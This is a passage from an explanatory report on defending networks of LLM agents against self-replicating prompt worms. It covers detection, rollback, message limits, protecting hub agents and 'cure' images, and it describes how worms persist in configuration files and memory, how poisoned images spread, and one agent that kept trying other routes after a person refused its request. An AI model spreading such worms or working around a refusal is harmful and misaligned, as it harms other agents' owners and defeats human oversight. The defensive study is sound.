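- If it has no flagged neighbor but is close to an attacker or has a rising score, the software flags its most suspicious neighbor as the likely source.

The software replaces each attack agent with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and copies that agent's role, memory and tools as well. An infected agent keeps its place and links, but another model rewrites its replies to remove harmful content. Zhou and colleagues expect the infected agent to recover as it receives more sound answers from the others.

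They compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard and several other defenses. These are the attack success rates after three rounds for GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts:

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt injection, arithmetic | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
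| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory attack | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Results with the model Qwen3-235B were similar, except that a set of access rules called AgentSafe did better against tool attacks, at 0.3% compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. For the chain, tree and star layouts, Zhou and colleagues report only combined averages. Average attack success with INFA-Guard was at least 3% lower than with the other defenses, and 8% lower than with G-Safeguard for memory attacks. In a team of 50 agents, INFA-Guard reduced attack success from 17.3% to 9.2% without retraining. It increased the text the models read by 7% and the text they wrote by 9%.

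**Neither team tested an attack that replicates itself.** An agent persuaded by the attackers might repeat the wrong answer, but the attack didn't have to copy its own instructions or save itself in a file. The results therefore show that the graph can help locate harmful influence, but not how much either defense would slow a worm.

Some features of INFA-Guard might work badly against worms. Rewriting an agent's replies leaves the worm in the agent's configuration file, so the agent could infect others whenever the filter missed a copy. Replacing an attacker with a copy of another agent would spread the worm if that other agent were an undetected carrier. The rule about neighbors relies on infections traveling only along the graph's links. An agent infected by AgentWorm through a web page or skill might have no infected neighbor, and INFA-Guard could treat its detection as a false alarm.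 Adding shared files, web pages and skills to the graph might help.

### Why restarting or deleting one entry isn't enough

Restarting an infected agent doesn't clean it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AgentWorm survived five restarts in every trial. Its payload ran again after 90% of restarts when the infection came through skills, 82% when it came through web pages and 78% when it came through direct messages.

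Deleting the worm by hand requires finding every part of it. AgentWorm adds both a startup step and a general rule for conversations to the configuration file, so removing only the startup step could leave the agent as a silent carrier.

The Zombie Agents attack makes deletion harder still because it can replace deleted copies. Yang and colleagues designed the injection to send the agent back to the malicious page during later tasks, and each visit can add another copy to memory. Agents with a memory database accumulated about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. An operator who misses a copy or leaves the page accessible may soon have to start again, so the page should be blocked first. Yang and colleagues didn't test any way of purging the memory.

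Searching for suspicious instructions won't find every planted memory. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes planted memories that look like records of successful past work and contain no explicit harmful instructions. They kept affecting the agent's behavior until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory. An agent can also learn new procedures from a poisoned one (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026), so the harm may remain after the original entry is deleted.

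### Tracing what came from an infected memory

Provenance labels, which record where each memory came from, can narrow the search for poisoned memories. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for agents' memories that includes a provenance field, and reports that this field was the strongest aid to recovering a poisoned memory store. Even simple deletion can be difficult in some software. Munirathinam notes that Cognee, a memory system for agents, doesn't reveal its record numbers through its public interface, so outside programs can't delete individual records.

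Another approach is to probe memories with weak cues and suppress the entries that show signs of poisoning (*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, 2026). This is difficult because poisoned memories are often entangled with useful ones.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, trace the consequences of a bad memory instead. Their method starts after someone has identified the faulty entry, and it needs a log of what the agent used at each step:

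1. The software follows the log from the faulty entry to every claim, plan, action and later memory that depended on it.
2. It keeps any of these that also have support from an unaffected source.
3. It deletes the faulty entry and quarantines unsupported memories that repeat a distinctive detail from it, such as a number or date.
4. It reruns only the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer.

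On 150 constructed cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, this method corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also kept every harmless memory. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the fault returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method.

Against a worm, the higher recurrence rate would probably outweigh the better answers, because one surviving copy can restart the infection. Step 3 is a particular weakness because a paraphrased instruction to pass something on may contain no distinctive number or date, and the software would then leave it active. Step 2 is also lenient, since it keeps a claim or plan that has a single unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of it. These choices make sense for repairing a customer's hotel booking, where deleting too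 much is harmful, but an operator facing a worm would want stricter settings.

Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rolling back an agent's memory cannot recall messages or payments it has already sent. Any agent that received the worm still needs separate treatment.

### Rolling back to a clean snapshot

Restoring a snapshot avoids having to find every copy of the worm, provided the snapshot is older than the infection and includes everything the worm changed. None of these teams tested a purge or rollback against a prompt worm. The closest published test is of the OpenClaw sandbox, which stopped AgentWorm from persisting by discarding each session's changes. It shows that restoring files works when the saved copy was never infected, but it doesn't test whether an operator can find a clean copy after an outbreak.

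Suppose a team's agents share a notes file, and the operator saves a snapshot of each agent every night at 11 p.m.:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11 p.m. | The operator saves the last clean snapshot |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | An agent catches a worm and saves it in its configuration file |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The agent copies the worm into the shared notes |
| Tuesday to Thursday, 11 p.m. | Three more snapshots save the worm along with the agent's work |
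| Friday, 9 a.m. | A detector flags the agent, and the operator quarantines it |
| Friday, 10 a.m. | The operator restores Thursday's snapshot, which is still infected |
| Friday, noon | The operator restores Monday's snapshot, which is clean |
| Friday, 12:15 p.m. | The agent reconnects, reads the shared notes and catches the worm again |

The operator's first mistake was to assume that the latest snapshot was clean. If a worm never disappears by itself, as in the AgentWorm restart test, every snapshot after the infection should contain it. The operator can test the middle snapshot and keep halving the range to find the last clean one, which would take about five tests for 30 snapshots. Each test could start the agent from the snapshot in isolation and repeat the harmless-request check from the AgentWorm trials. A worm that spreads only under certain conditions could still pass this check.

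The second mistake was reconnecting the agent before cleaning the notes. A safer order would be to quarantine every agent that reads the notes, block the original source of the worm, clean or restore the notes, and only then restore and reconnect the agents. Messages held during quarantine also need checking, because delivering them could restart the outbreak.

Even when done properly, the rollback erases more than three days of the agent's memories. The operator could add back entries from trusted sources one at a time, but each one could restore the worm. The restored agent is also as easy to infect as it was on Monday, so it needs new protection, such as a warning or a sandbox, before it rejoins the other agents.

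## Limiting and approving the messages agents send

A restored agent can catch the same worm again, and an infected agent can send several copies before a detector that needs several alarms identifies it. Controls on sending reduce how many copies go out in the meantime. They apply to every agent, so nobody has to know which ones are infected.

A **rate limit** caps how many messages an agent can send, or how many new recipients it can contact, in a given time. **Approval** holds a message until a person or a program accepts it. A **circuit breaker** leaves traffic alone until some count crosses a threshold, then halts a whole channel or network. (The name also belongs to an unrelated technique for training models to break off harmful answers.)

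Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these controls against a self-replicating prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't include them in their defense trials. In the closest test, Zha and Wang turned messaging off altogether, which stopped the spread but left the infection in place. The case for these controls rests on older computer worms, arithmetic, and studies of people who have to approve what software does.

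### Williamson's virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper from Hewlett-Packard Labs, Williamson noted that an infected computer tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. Healthy computers contact new machines less often and keep returning to the same few. Delaying only the first contact with a new machine should therefore slow a worm without affecting most ordinary traffic.

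Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that does this:

1. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to these go out immediately.
2. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the program releases the request at the front of the queue, and that machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
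4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

The queue is a rate limit, and the cutoff at 100 is a circuit breaker for a single machine. A harmless request caught in the queue still goes out, usually after a delay too short to notice. In early trials on researchers' own computers, nobody reported a slower network.

A computer infected with the Nimda worm filled the queue in a quarter of a second, and only one connection got out. A slower test worm, which tried to make 20 connections a second, took about five seconds to fill the queue, and five connections got out.

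The throttle protects other machines from its host but doesn't protect the host itself. On a test network of 16 computers, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had a throttle, and took no longer when half did. With throttles on three-quarters of the machines, it reached only about half the network in the same time. It didn't spread when every machine had a throttle.

### What changes when the sender is an agent

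Worms that spread between agents can be much slower. In Cohen's email network, each infected client infected 20 others within one to three days. A limit of one new recipient per second allows 86,400 a day, so it would never have affected that worm. A limit for agents would have to count new recipients over hours or days.

A healthy agent's activity can also resemble the Nimda worm's more closely than a healthy office computer's did in 2003. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, found that about a quarter of the gaps between actions lasted less than a second, because agents worked in bursts and then went quiet.

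A per-second limit would delay those harmless bursts, while a daily limit would let them through. Agents on the site also had few steady partners. Only 3.3% of the pairings between agents ran in both directions, so contact with a stranger is a poor warning sign there. It should be a better one inside a company, where an agent deals with the same colleagues every day.

Williamson adapted the throttle to email in 2003, relying on viruses sending mail much faster than people did, and to different addresses. But one of AgentWorm's instructions is to attach the worm to the infected agent's ordinary replies and to any tool results that others can see. The agent can then spread the worm without sending more messages than before or writing to new recipients.

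Moltbook introduced limits on comments at the end of January 2026 and on new agents' posts and comments in early February. According to *Form Without Function*, the January limits had no visible effect. The site also makes agents solve a disguised math problem before a post appears, but infected agents can presumably solve it as well as healthy ones. One drawback of the limits, reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), is that agents that had reached them kept running sessions that produced no visible output. Neither study measured worms. The self-spreading posts that Papadopoulos and colleagues found on Moltbook mostly faded once a few automated accounts stopped posting, so it is hard to know whether the limits contributed to the decline.

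### How soon an agent has to be cleaned

Suppose a worm infects two in five of the new agents it reaches. An infected agent then infects one other, on average, for every 2.5 agents it reaches. The reproduction number is 0.4 times the number of new agents it reaches per day, times the number of days before someone cleans it:

| New agents reached per day | Cleaned after 1 day | Cleaned after 2 days | Cleaned after 5 days |
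|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |

Even the strictest limit in the table fails to end the outbreak if owners take five days to clean their agents. The outbreak ends only if an infected agent messages fewer than 2.5 others, on average, before its owner cleans it. For a worm as infectious as AgentWorm, which spread in about 73% of trials, the threshold is about 1.4.

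A message limit that can't end an outbreak still slows it. If nobody cleans infected agents and uninfected ones are plentiful, a limit of ten messages a day lets the number of infected agents grow fivefold daily, so one infection becomes a thousand in under five days. With a limit of one message a day, that takes about three weeks, which may be long enough for someone to find the malicious page or package and take it down.

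In the epidemic projection by Zhang and colleagues, the worm's persistence also depends on how many agents operators clean. At AgentWorm's overall success rate of 63%, with one contact per round, 100 infected agents become 163. If operators then clean half of them, about 82 remain, and the outbreak shrinks. With two contacts, the 100 become 226 and cleaning half leaves 113, so the worm persists. It also persists with one contact if operators clean only 5% per round.

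### Capping messages or new recipients

A cap on total messages is simple to enforce, but it has to be high enough for a busy agent's normal work. An agent might send about 40 messages a day to ten regular contacts and occasionally write to a stranger. A daily cap of 50 messages would hardly affect it, but if it caught a worm, it could send the worm to 50 new strangers every day.

A cap of two new recipients a day would limit the same agent to its ten regular contacts and ten strangers over those five days. That is a large improvement, but the regular contacts alone are enough to sustain an outbreak. At two infections for every five agents reached, ten contacts mean four new infections, possibly on the first day. The cap mainly helps contain the worm within groups of agents that already talk to each other. In a closed team, the worm soon runs out of uninfected agents, and the cap slows its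 spread to other teams.

AgentWorm was considerably more successful with repeated attempts. A cap on new recipients doesn't stop an infected agent from repeatedly messaging the same target, but a cap on messages does limit this, because each attempt uses up some of the day's allowance. An operator might reasonably use both.

Both caps fail if the software counts a post in a shared channel as one message to one recipient. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, shows how much the number of readers matters. The most resistant model it considers, Claude Opus 4.6, followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time in one benchmark. At that rate, ten readers are enough to push the reproduction number just above one. With ten readers, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, and with 20 the chance rises to 85%.

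The true risk should be lower than the 10.7% success rate suggests, because the benchmark's attacks didn't have to make agents pass them on. A stronger attack could raise the risk again. At a 63% success rate, two readers per message are enough for a worm to spread. In both cases, the calculation supports capping how many agents one message can reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes building such caps into agent communication standards as an open problem.

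### Approval before sending

If an owner recognizes a worm in an outgoing message and has the agent cleaned, the catch ends that agent's infection as well as blocking the message. An owner who catches half of the worm's messages lets one out, on average, before the first catch. If two in five of the messages let out cause an infection, the reproduction number is 0.4. An owner who catches one in ten lets out nine on average, for a reproduction number of 3.6. At the same infection rate, the outbreak shrinks if owners catch more than about 29% of the worm's messages. These figures assume that each message goes to one new agent and that catches are independent.

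Worm messages are rare enough that even an attentive owner may stop reading carefully before one arrives. In the earlier hypothetical network, with 100 worm messages in a million, an owner who approved 20 messages a day would see one about every 500 days. An owner who has stopped reading will probably miss the second copy as well as the first, so the chances of catching each copy wouldn't be independent.

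Studies of other kinds of approval suggest that people do stop reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that in human reviews of code written by AI agents, approvals rose over time while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of that change may reflect well-earned trust, but trust alone presumably wouldn't have made reviewers inspect the agents' work less closely. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

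Other users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, since they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. In one of the OpenClaw complaints that Zhang and colleagues collected, an operator reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approvals and downgraded. Those approvals were for commands, but approving messages could easily take as long, since 20 a day at a minute each is 20 minutes.

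An owner therefore has to choose which messages to check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* suggests requiring human approval only for actions that are irreversible, large or unfamiliar. To catch a worm, the obvious messages to check are those to new recipients, posts with many readers, and messages that tell other agents to change their settings or pass something on. Checking only messages to new recipients would miss a worm in an ordinary reply, so a detector such as the Virtual Donkey could also select suspicious replies.

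The approval prompt should show who will read the message and where its text came from, because a worm written as a routine configuration change may look harmless on its own. Permissions should also expire, because if an owner gives an agent lasting permission to post in a channel, a worm that arrives the next day can use it. The programming agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve either one action or a kind of action for the rest of the session or longer.

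When a person refuses to let an agent send a message, the software should hold back the same text wherever else the agent tries to send it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests and found that the agent kept trying other approaches. An infected agent that can't email a worm might put it in a shared document instead.

Automatic approval avoids fatigue among human reviewers. Fixed rules can check the recipient, the number of readers and any taint label without interpreting the message. A second model can assess less obvious cases, but the worm may manipulate it too.

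### Circuit breakers for agent traffic

Some agent designs control costs with circuit breakers, an idea borrowed from stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a breaker that trips when the text sent to the model grows too much from one turn to the next. The strictest setting trips at growth of more than 5,000 tokens and, under a separate rule, limits each session to ten tool calls. If sending a message counts as a tool call, the second rule also limits how many messages a worm can send per session, but a worm in persistent memory can send more in each new session.

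A circuit breaker against worms would have to track activity across many agents. With lineage records, it could halt a channel when 20 agents had sent text descended from the same outside source within an hour. If a worm started in one agent and the number of infected agents doubled every ten minutes, the breaker would trip after about 43 minutes, with 20 agents infected. If the breaker only alerted a person, who took half an hour to decide, about 160 agents would be infected by then.

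Agents can reply faster than that. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that half of the first comments on Moltbook posts arrived within 16 seconds, so a breaker on such a site would need to act automatically. This makes the threshold harder to choose, because twenty agents forwarding a popular announcement would also trip the breaker, and an attacker could trip it deliberately to stop everyone's work. A higher threshold avoids some of these halts but lets the worm infect more agents first.

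A worm that spreads slowly might never reach 20 senders in an hour. A second count over a week would catch more slow outbreaks but also include more harmless forwarding. Rate limits help because they keep a fast worm from infecting many agents before the breaker trips, and slow worms leave more time for cleaning.

Agents on a halted channel can still spread the worm through the other channels they use, so the operator may have to pause several at once. A model provider could go further and shut off the agents' access to the model. In either case, the infected agents need cleaning before traffic resumes. If a breaker just resets after an hour, the same infected agents can send the worm to the same readers again.

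## Protecting the most connected agents first

Limits on sending apply equally to every agent, but some agents can infect many more agents than most can. An operator who can give only some agents strong protection, such as a sandbox or human approval, has to choose which ones.

### Protecting agents at random

The simplest calculation assumes even mixing, meaning that an infected agent is equally likely to pass the worm to any other. If a worm has a reproduction number R of 4 and protection always works, protecting half the agents prevents half the infections and lowers R to 2. In general, protecting a share g of the agents lowers R to R × (1 − g), which is below one when g is more than 1 − 1/R. For an R of 4, this requires protecting more than 75% of agents.

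Weaker protection has to cover more agents, about 94% of them if it blocks four in five infections. Rules as strong as the strictest that Zhang and colleagues tested against AgentWorm would leave R at about 2.3 even if every agent had them.

### Why a few agents matter so much

A highly connected agent, or hub, is more likely to catch a worm because more agents write to it, and once infected, it can spread the worm to more agents.

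In a hypothetical network of 1,000 agents, 950 have 4 contacts each and 50 hubs have 40 each. The average is 5.8 contacts, but the hubs account for 2,000 of the 5,800 link ends, so a worm following a random link reaches a hub about 34% of the time. The agents it reaches have 16.4 contacts on average. If the worm crosses one link in four before someone cleans the agent, R is about 4.1.

| Agents protected | Reproduction number |
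|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| 50 at random | 3.9 |
| The 50 hubs | 0.7 |

Protecting the hubs also removes about a third of the other agents' contacts. To end the outbreak by protecting agents at random, the operator would need to protect about 76% of them, rather than just the 5% that are hubs.

The formulas behind this example come from *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002), which calls the method targeted immunization. The paper simulates an infection that members can catch again after recovering, as a restored agent can. In an evenly connected network, the infection died out when about 38.5% of members were protected, and choosing the most connected ones did no better. In a network with a few very large hubs, protecting the most connected 16% was enough, while random protection failed unless it covered nearly every member. On a map of the Internet with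 6,313 nodes, protecting 25% at random reduced infections by less than half.

Targeting works only if the worm can't sustain itself among the remaining agents. AgentWorm spread in about 73% of trials. At that rate per link, R in the 1,000-agent example would still be about 2.2 after the operator had protected every hub. *Finding Super-spreaders in SIS Epidemics* (2026) simulates a similar case, in a network of ten hubs and 1,000 other members with four contacts each, where the infection was strong enough to persist even without the hubs. Against a worm like that, the operator also needs to protect ordinary agents, such as with a warning or a message cap.

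### Finding hubs without a map

A company can count its agents' contacts from message logs, but nobody has such a count for agents that belong to thousands of owners. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), proposed acquaintance immunization for networks where these counts are unknown. (This is a different Cohen from the Morris II researcher.) Someone picks a member at random, asks it to name a random contact, and protects that contact.

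This works because hubs appear in many contact lists. In the 1,000-agent example, a randomly chosen agent is a hub 5% of the time, while a randomly chosen contact is a hub about 34% of the time. For many networks with large hubs, the method reduced the share that needed protection from nearly 100% to about 25%. Protecting only members named at least twice reduced it further. Where some links carry more traffic than others, choosing the contacts with the heaviest traffic helps, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014).

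Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham expected less manipulation than with targeted immunization, because members report on their contacts instead of on themselves. They also suggested skipping a few named contacts and protecting a few members at random. An infected agent could still name a fake account, so it would be safer for software outside the model to pick the contact from the agent's message log.

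### The network threshold

The number of contacts each agent has doesn't show how those contacts are arranged across the network. A more general measure starts with a contact matrix, a table with a row and a column for every agent. Each entry is 1 if the two agents are in contact and 0 otherwise.

The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the average factor by which the number of messages would eventually grow each round if every agent forwarded everything it received to all its contacts. If every agent has six contacts, λ₁ is 6. Hubs and tightly connected groups raise it.

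Let β be the chance that an infected agent infects a particular contact in one round, and δ the chance that someone cleans the infected agent in that round. The infection dies out if

β/δ < 1/λ₁

In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed that λ₁ captures the effect of the network's shape in a wide range of epidemic models. The condition above is the same whether cleaned agents become immune or can catch the worm again. Prakash and colleagues concluded that defenders should choose the members whose protection lowers λ₁ the most.

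A network below the threshold is safe from a lasting outbreak, but one above it may be safe too. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié give the example of a ring in which each member has two neighbors. Its λ₁ is 2, so the rule guarantees safety only if the infection crosses fewer than half the links. But if members become immune after infection, the outbreak stays small at any transmission rate below 100%.

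Prakash and colleagues also warn that choosing members by their number of contacts can miss those who connect separate groups. Protecting such agents helps containment, even though it may barely lower λ₁. For example, suppose two teams of ten agents, each messaging everyone else on their team, are joined by one agent with a single contact in each team. Protecting the connecting agent stops a worm from spreading between the teams, but lowers λ₁ only from about 9.02 to 9 because the worm can still spread within either team.

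### One orchestrator and 25 workers

Many agent teams have a star layout, in which workers exchange messages only with an orchestrator. With 25 workers, λ₁ is 5. The orchestrator can forward a message from one worker to all 25, so messages can multiply 25-fold in two rounds, equivalent to fivefold per round.

Each protected worker reduces the number under the square root by one:

| Agents protected | λ₁ | Worm dies out if β/δ is below |
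|---|---|---|
| None | √25 = 5 | 0.20 |
| 1 worker | √24 ≈ 4.9 | 0.204 |
| 8 workers | √17 ≈ 4.1 | 0.24 |
| 16 workers | √9 = 3 | 0.33 |
| The orchestrator | 0 | Any value |

If a worm infects a given contact in 6% of rounds and the operator cleans 25% of infected agents per round, β/δ is 0.24. To get below the threshold, the operator would have to protect either eight workers or just the orchestrator, because protecting the orchestrator would leave no path between workers.

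The outcome also depends on where the infection starts. Draief and colleagues analyze a star network in which each infected agent tries to infect each contact once and then becomes immune. By their formulas, a worm that crosses 18% of links in this team infects 5.5 agents on average if it starts with the orchestrator and two if it starts with a worker. At AgentWorm's rate of 73%, the averages are about 19 and 14.5. If the orchestrator is fully protected, a worm that starts with one worker infects no other agent.

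Full protection has to mean more for an agent than for a vaccinated person, because an orchestrator can refuse to obey a worm and still paste it into another worker's instructions, much as the orchestrator did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' job-applicant experiment. An orchestrator therefore needs controls on what it forwards, such as taint labels that the workers' software enforces, even though label creep is worst for orchestrators.

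### Links that run one way

The matrix in these examples assumes that infection can cross a link in both directions. Messages have a direction, and many agents read from one group and write to another. Counting contacts can therefore rank them wrongly:

| Agent | Reads from | Writes to | Total contacts | Routes through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox sorter | 50 | 1 | 51 | 50 |
| Newsletter writer | 1 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
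| Coordinator | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The coordinator has the fewest contacts, but a worm can take more routes between agents through it than through any other agent. An operator with message logs should count the agents on each side separately.

Even when links run one way, the eigenvalue condition guarantees that an outbreak dies out, according to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014). But the outbreak can do a lot of damage first. In a pipeline where text only moves forward, λ₁ is zero, yet a worm that starts at the first agent can infect every other agent.

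Hubs also matter less if each agent has a fixed message allowance. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves this for errors that spread between equally susceptible agents. If every sender divides the same allowance among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link and leaves the threshold for spread unchanged. A fixed allowance could therefore remove much of a hub's advantage, provided the software counts every reader of a message against it. A forum post reaches every member at once, so a forum acts as a hub even if none of its members do.

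### Hubs that a diagram of agents leaves out

Shared files can have the same effect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and can't message each other, but read and write files that their owners exchange. The attack copied itself into an assistant's memory and then into files the assistant wrote later, with help from an outside service that restored the attack's wording.

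In 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected starting files, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the run. About 53% of infected assistants did not infect any others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and the researchers attribute 22 of the run's 30 infections to it. A diagram of who messages whom would have shown no links between these assistants. The researchers suggest screening widely shared files first, but they didn't test this.

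A skill marketplace could concentrate infections even more. If 10,000 agents install the same skill, a worm in that skill can reach all of them without any agent sending a message. An operator should include files, channels and skills when mapping the network, and screen the most widely used ones before they reach any agent.

### Where a worm gets in and whom attackers target

An orchestrator reads whatever its workers report, so untrusted text can reach it from any of them. But a worker may read that text first. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that outsiders can reach only agents in outward-facing roles, such as reading email or browsing the web. If one worker handles all outside text, protecting it could keep the worm out, even though doing so barely changes λ₁. Protecting the orchestrator limits the damage if the worm still gets in. An operator who can protect only two agents should probably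 choose that worker and the orchestrator.

Attackers can also use the structure of a team of agents to plan an attack's route. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes such an attack, which succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on two existing applications, one with 8 agents and the other with 12.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how much an attacker gains from a well-connected position. They simulated 10,000 agents that repeatedly chose between two words and tried to match their partners. The agents' choices followed patterns taken from four language models. Once everyone had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with stubborn ones that always used the other. These are the median shares of stubborn agents needed to change the whole population's choice:

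| Position of stubborn agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least connected | 35% | 15% |

The attack didn't replicate itself, because the stubborn agents only kept repeating their word. But it shows why an orchestrator's protection has to withstand deliberate, repeated attacks.

### Tests that protected chosen agents

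The evidence from language-model agents is much thinner than the theory. *BlindGuard* (2025) comes closest to a test of protecting an orchestrator. It detects suspicious agents and cuts their outgoing links, much like G-Safeguard. In a star layout, containing the central agent immediately protected most of the others. But BlindGuard contains agents because they look suspicious, so the result doesn't show the benefit of protecting the center before an attack. The researchers also measured attack success over three rounds of discussion, not how many agents a self-replicating prompt infects.

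Other experiments didn't vary which agents received protection. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Peigné and colleagues vaccinated all seven agents in the chemistry laboratory, so nobody knows whether vaccinating only the best-connected ones would have worked. The worms that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested did replicate themselves. They mostly failed when they had to pass through one intermediary agent, but the researchers hadn't protected that agent. Zhang and colleagues assumed a network without hubs in the AgentWorm projection, so their results can't show what protecting hubs would achieve.

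A direct test could use the AgentWorm testbed with one orchestrator and several workers. Researchers would infect one worker, protect either the orchestrator or another worker, and count the infections in each case. They would also need to repeat the trials with the workers sharing a file, because a worm could then spread without going through the orchestrator.

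## Spreading cure content from agent to agent

Cure content is text or an image that spreads from agent to agent by the same route as the worm and either displaces the worm or makes agents resist it. It is meant to reach agents that no operator controls, whereas an operator can protect an orchestrator or screen a widely read file only with some control over it. The vaccine memories in the chemistry laboratory did not spread, so they protected only the agents in which researchers had placed them.

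Spreading a cure from agent to agent might be useful when no administrator can clean every agent, as with the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which belong to different people. The attack passed between them in shared files, in chains of up to eight hops. A cure might follow the same route, but the researchers didn't test one.

A cure that passes from agent to agent is also fast, because it can spread as quickly as the worm. A person who cleans agents one by one can clean only roughly the same number each day, however large the outbreak.

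### An image that infected a million agents

Researchers have tested cures in a setting that Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, built to study infectious images. Its agents run a model that reads both text and pictures. Each agent has a short chat history and its own album of images, and both drop their oldest entries when full. In every round, the software randomly pairs each questioner with an answerer:

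1. The questioner writes a plan for the chat, based on its history.
2. A retrieval program picks the image in the questioner's album that best matches the plan.
3. The questioner asks about the image and sends it along with the question.
4. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album.

The attacker makes small changes to an image so that the retrieval program tends to pick it whatever the plan, and that the model responds to it with harmful text. The image acts as a prompt worm. Agents pass on the image itself, so it doesn't weaken the way a paraphrased message does.

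Gu and colleagues put one such image in a single album among a million agents. Nearly all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. By their formula, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions for the attacker. They derived a condition for the infection to die out, but left open how to build a practical defense that meets it.

### How Cowpox makes a cure

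*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense for the same setting. It assumes the defender controls only a few agents, 4 of 128 in the main tests, and can't change the rest.

1. A Cowpox agent chats as usual, while a model checks its responses for harmful content.
2. When the check flags a response, the agent makes a cure by altering either the infected image or a harmless one. It keeps adjusting the picture until the retrieval program scores it above the infected image for the kind of plan that an infected agent writes.
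3. The agent replaces the infected image in its album with the cure, and sends the cure to a partner in a later chat.
4. The partner saves the cure. If the partner is infected, its history contains harmful chat, so its next plan matches the cure best. It then retrieves the cure and passes that on.
5. Uninfected agents save the cure too, which protects them until it drops out of their albums.

In one logged example, an agent named Mary received the infected image in round 3 and was passing it on by round 4. Mary received the cure in round 25 and began spreading it in round 26. The infected image was still in Mary's album, but the cure had a slightly higher score.

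Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if a cured questioner's chance of converting an infected answerer (ε) is greater than an infected questioner's chance of converting a cured answerer (η). The proof assumes that agents don't forget the cure, and it doesn't limit how long the infection takes to disappear.

The delay matters. Suppose half the agents in a network are infected, 10% are cured and 40% are neither, with ε at 0.8, η at 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of infecting an unprotected partner. By the equations in *Cowpox*, a net 1.25% of all agents go from infected to cured in the next round, while another 8% become infected. The infected share rises to about 57% even though the cure is stronger than the infection. It starts to fall only once there are more cured agents and fewer unprotected ones.

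### Infection with and without the cure

Wu and colleagues tested four versions of the attack. These are the ranges across the four, as shares of the 128 agents:

| Defense | Ever infected by round 32 | Highest share infected at once | Infected in round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 99–100% | 94–99% |
| Cure made from the infected image | 84–91% | 55–76% | 2–3% |
| Cure made from a harmless image | 84–92% | 55–78% | 0–3% |

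Cowpox ended the outbreak, but most agents had already caught the infection by then. It shortens infections far more than it prevents them. That is valuable if an infected agent does a little harm in every round, and much less so if the payload copies the owner's passwords in the first one. (The early figures also need caution. For two of the attacks without a cure, the published table has more agents infected in round 16 than had ever been infected by that round.)

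More Cowpox agents helped, because one of them encountered the infected image sooner. With 16, the infection peak fell to nearly 40%. When the researchers kept four Cowpox agents but enlarged the network to as many as 512, the peak came later and was higher. An operator would therefore need to add Cowpox agents as the network grew.

The researchers also tested an attacker who obtains the cure and alters it further until it outscores the original. They released this new image in round 65, and it caused a second wave with a much lower peak than the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender's task is easier, since a cure only has to rank higher in retrieval, while the attacker's image has to do that and also produce harmful responses. They conclude that a cure exists for any infected image. But each new image spreads freely until a Cowpox agent encounters it and recognizes the harm, and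 the researchers tested only one such release.

### Whether a cure could displace a text worm

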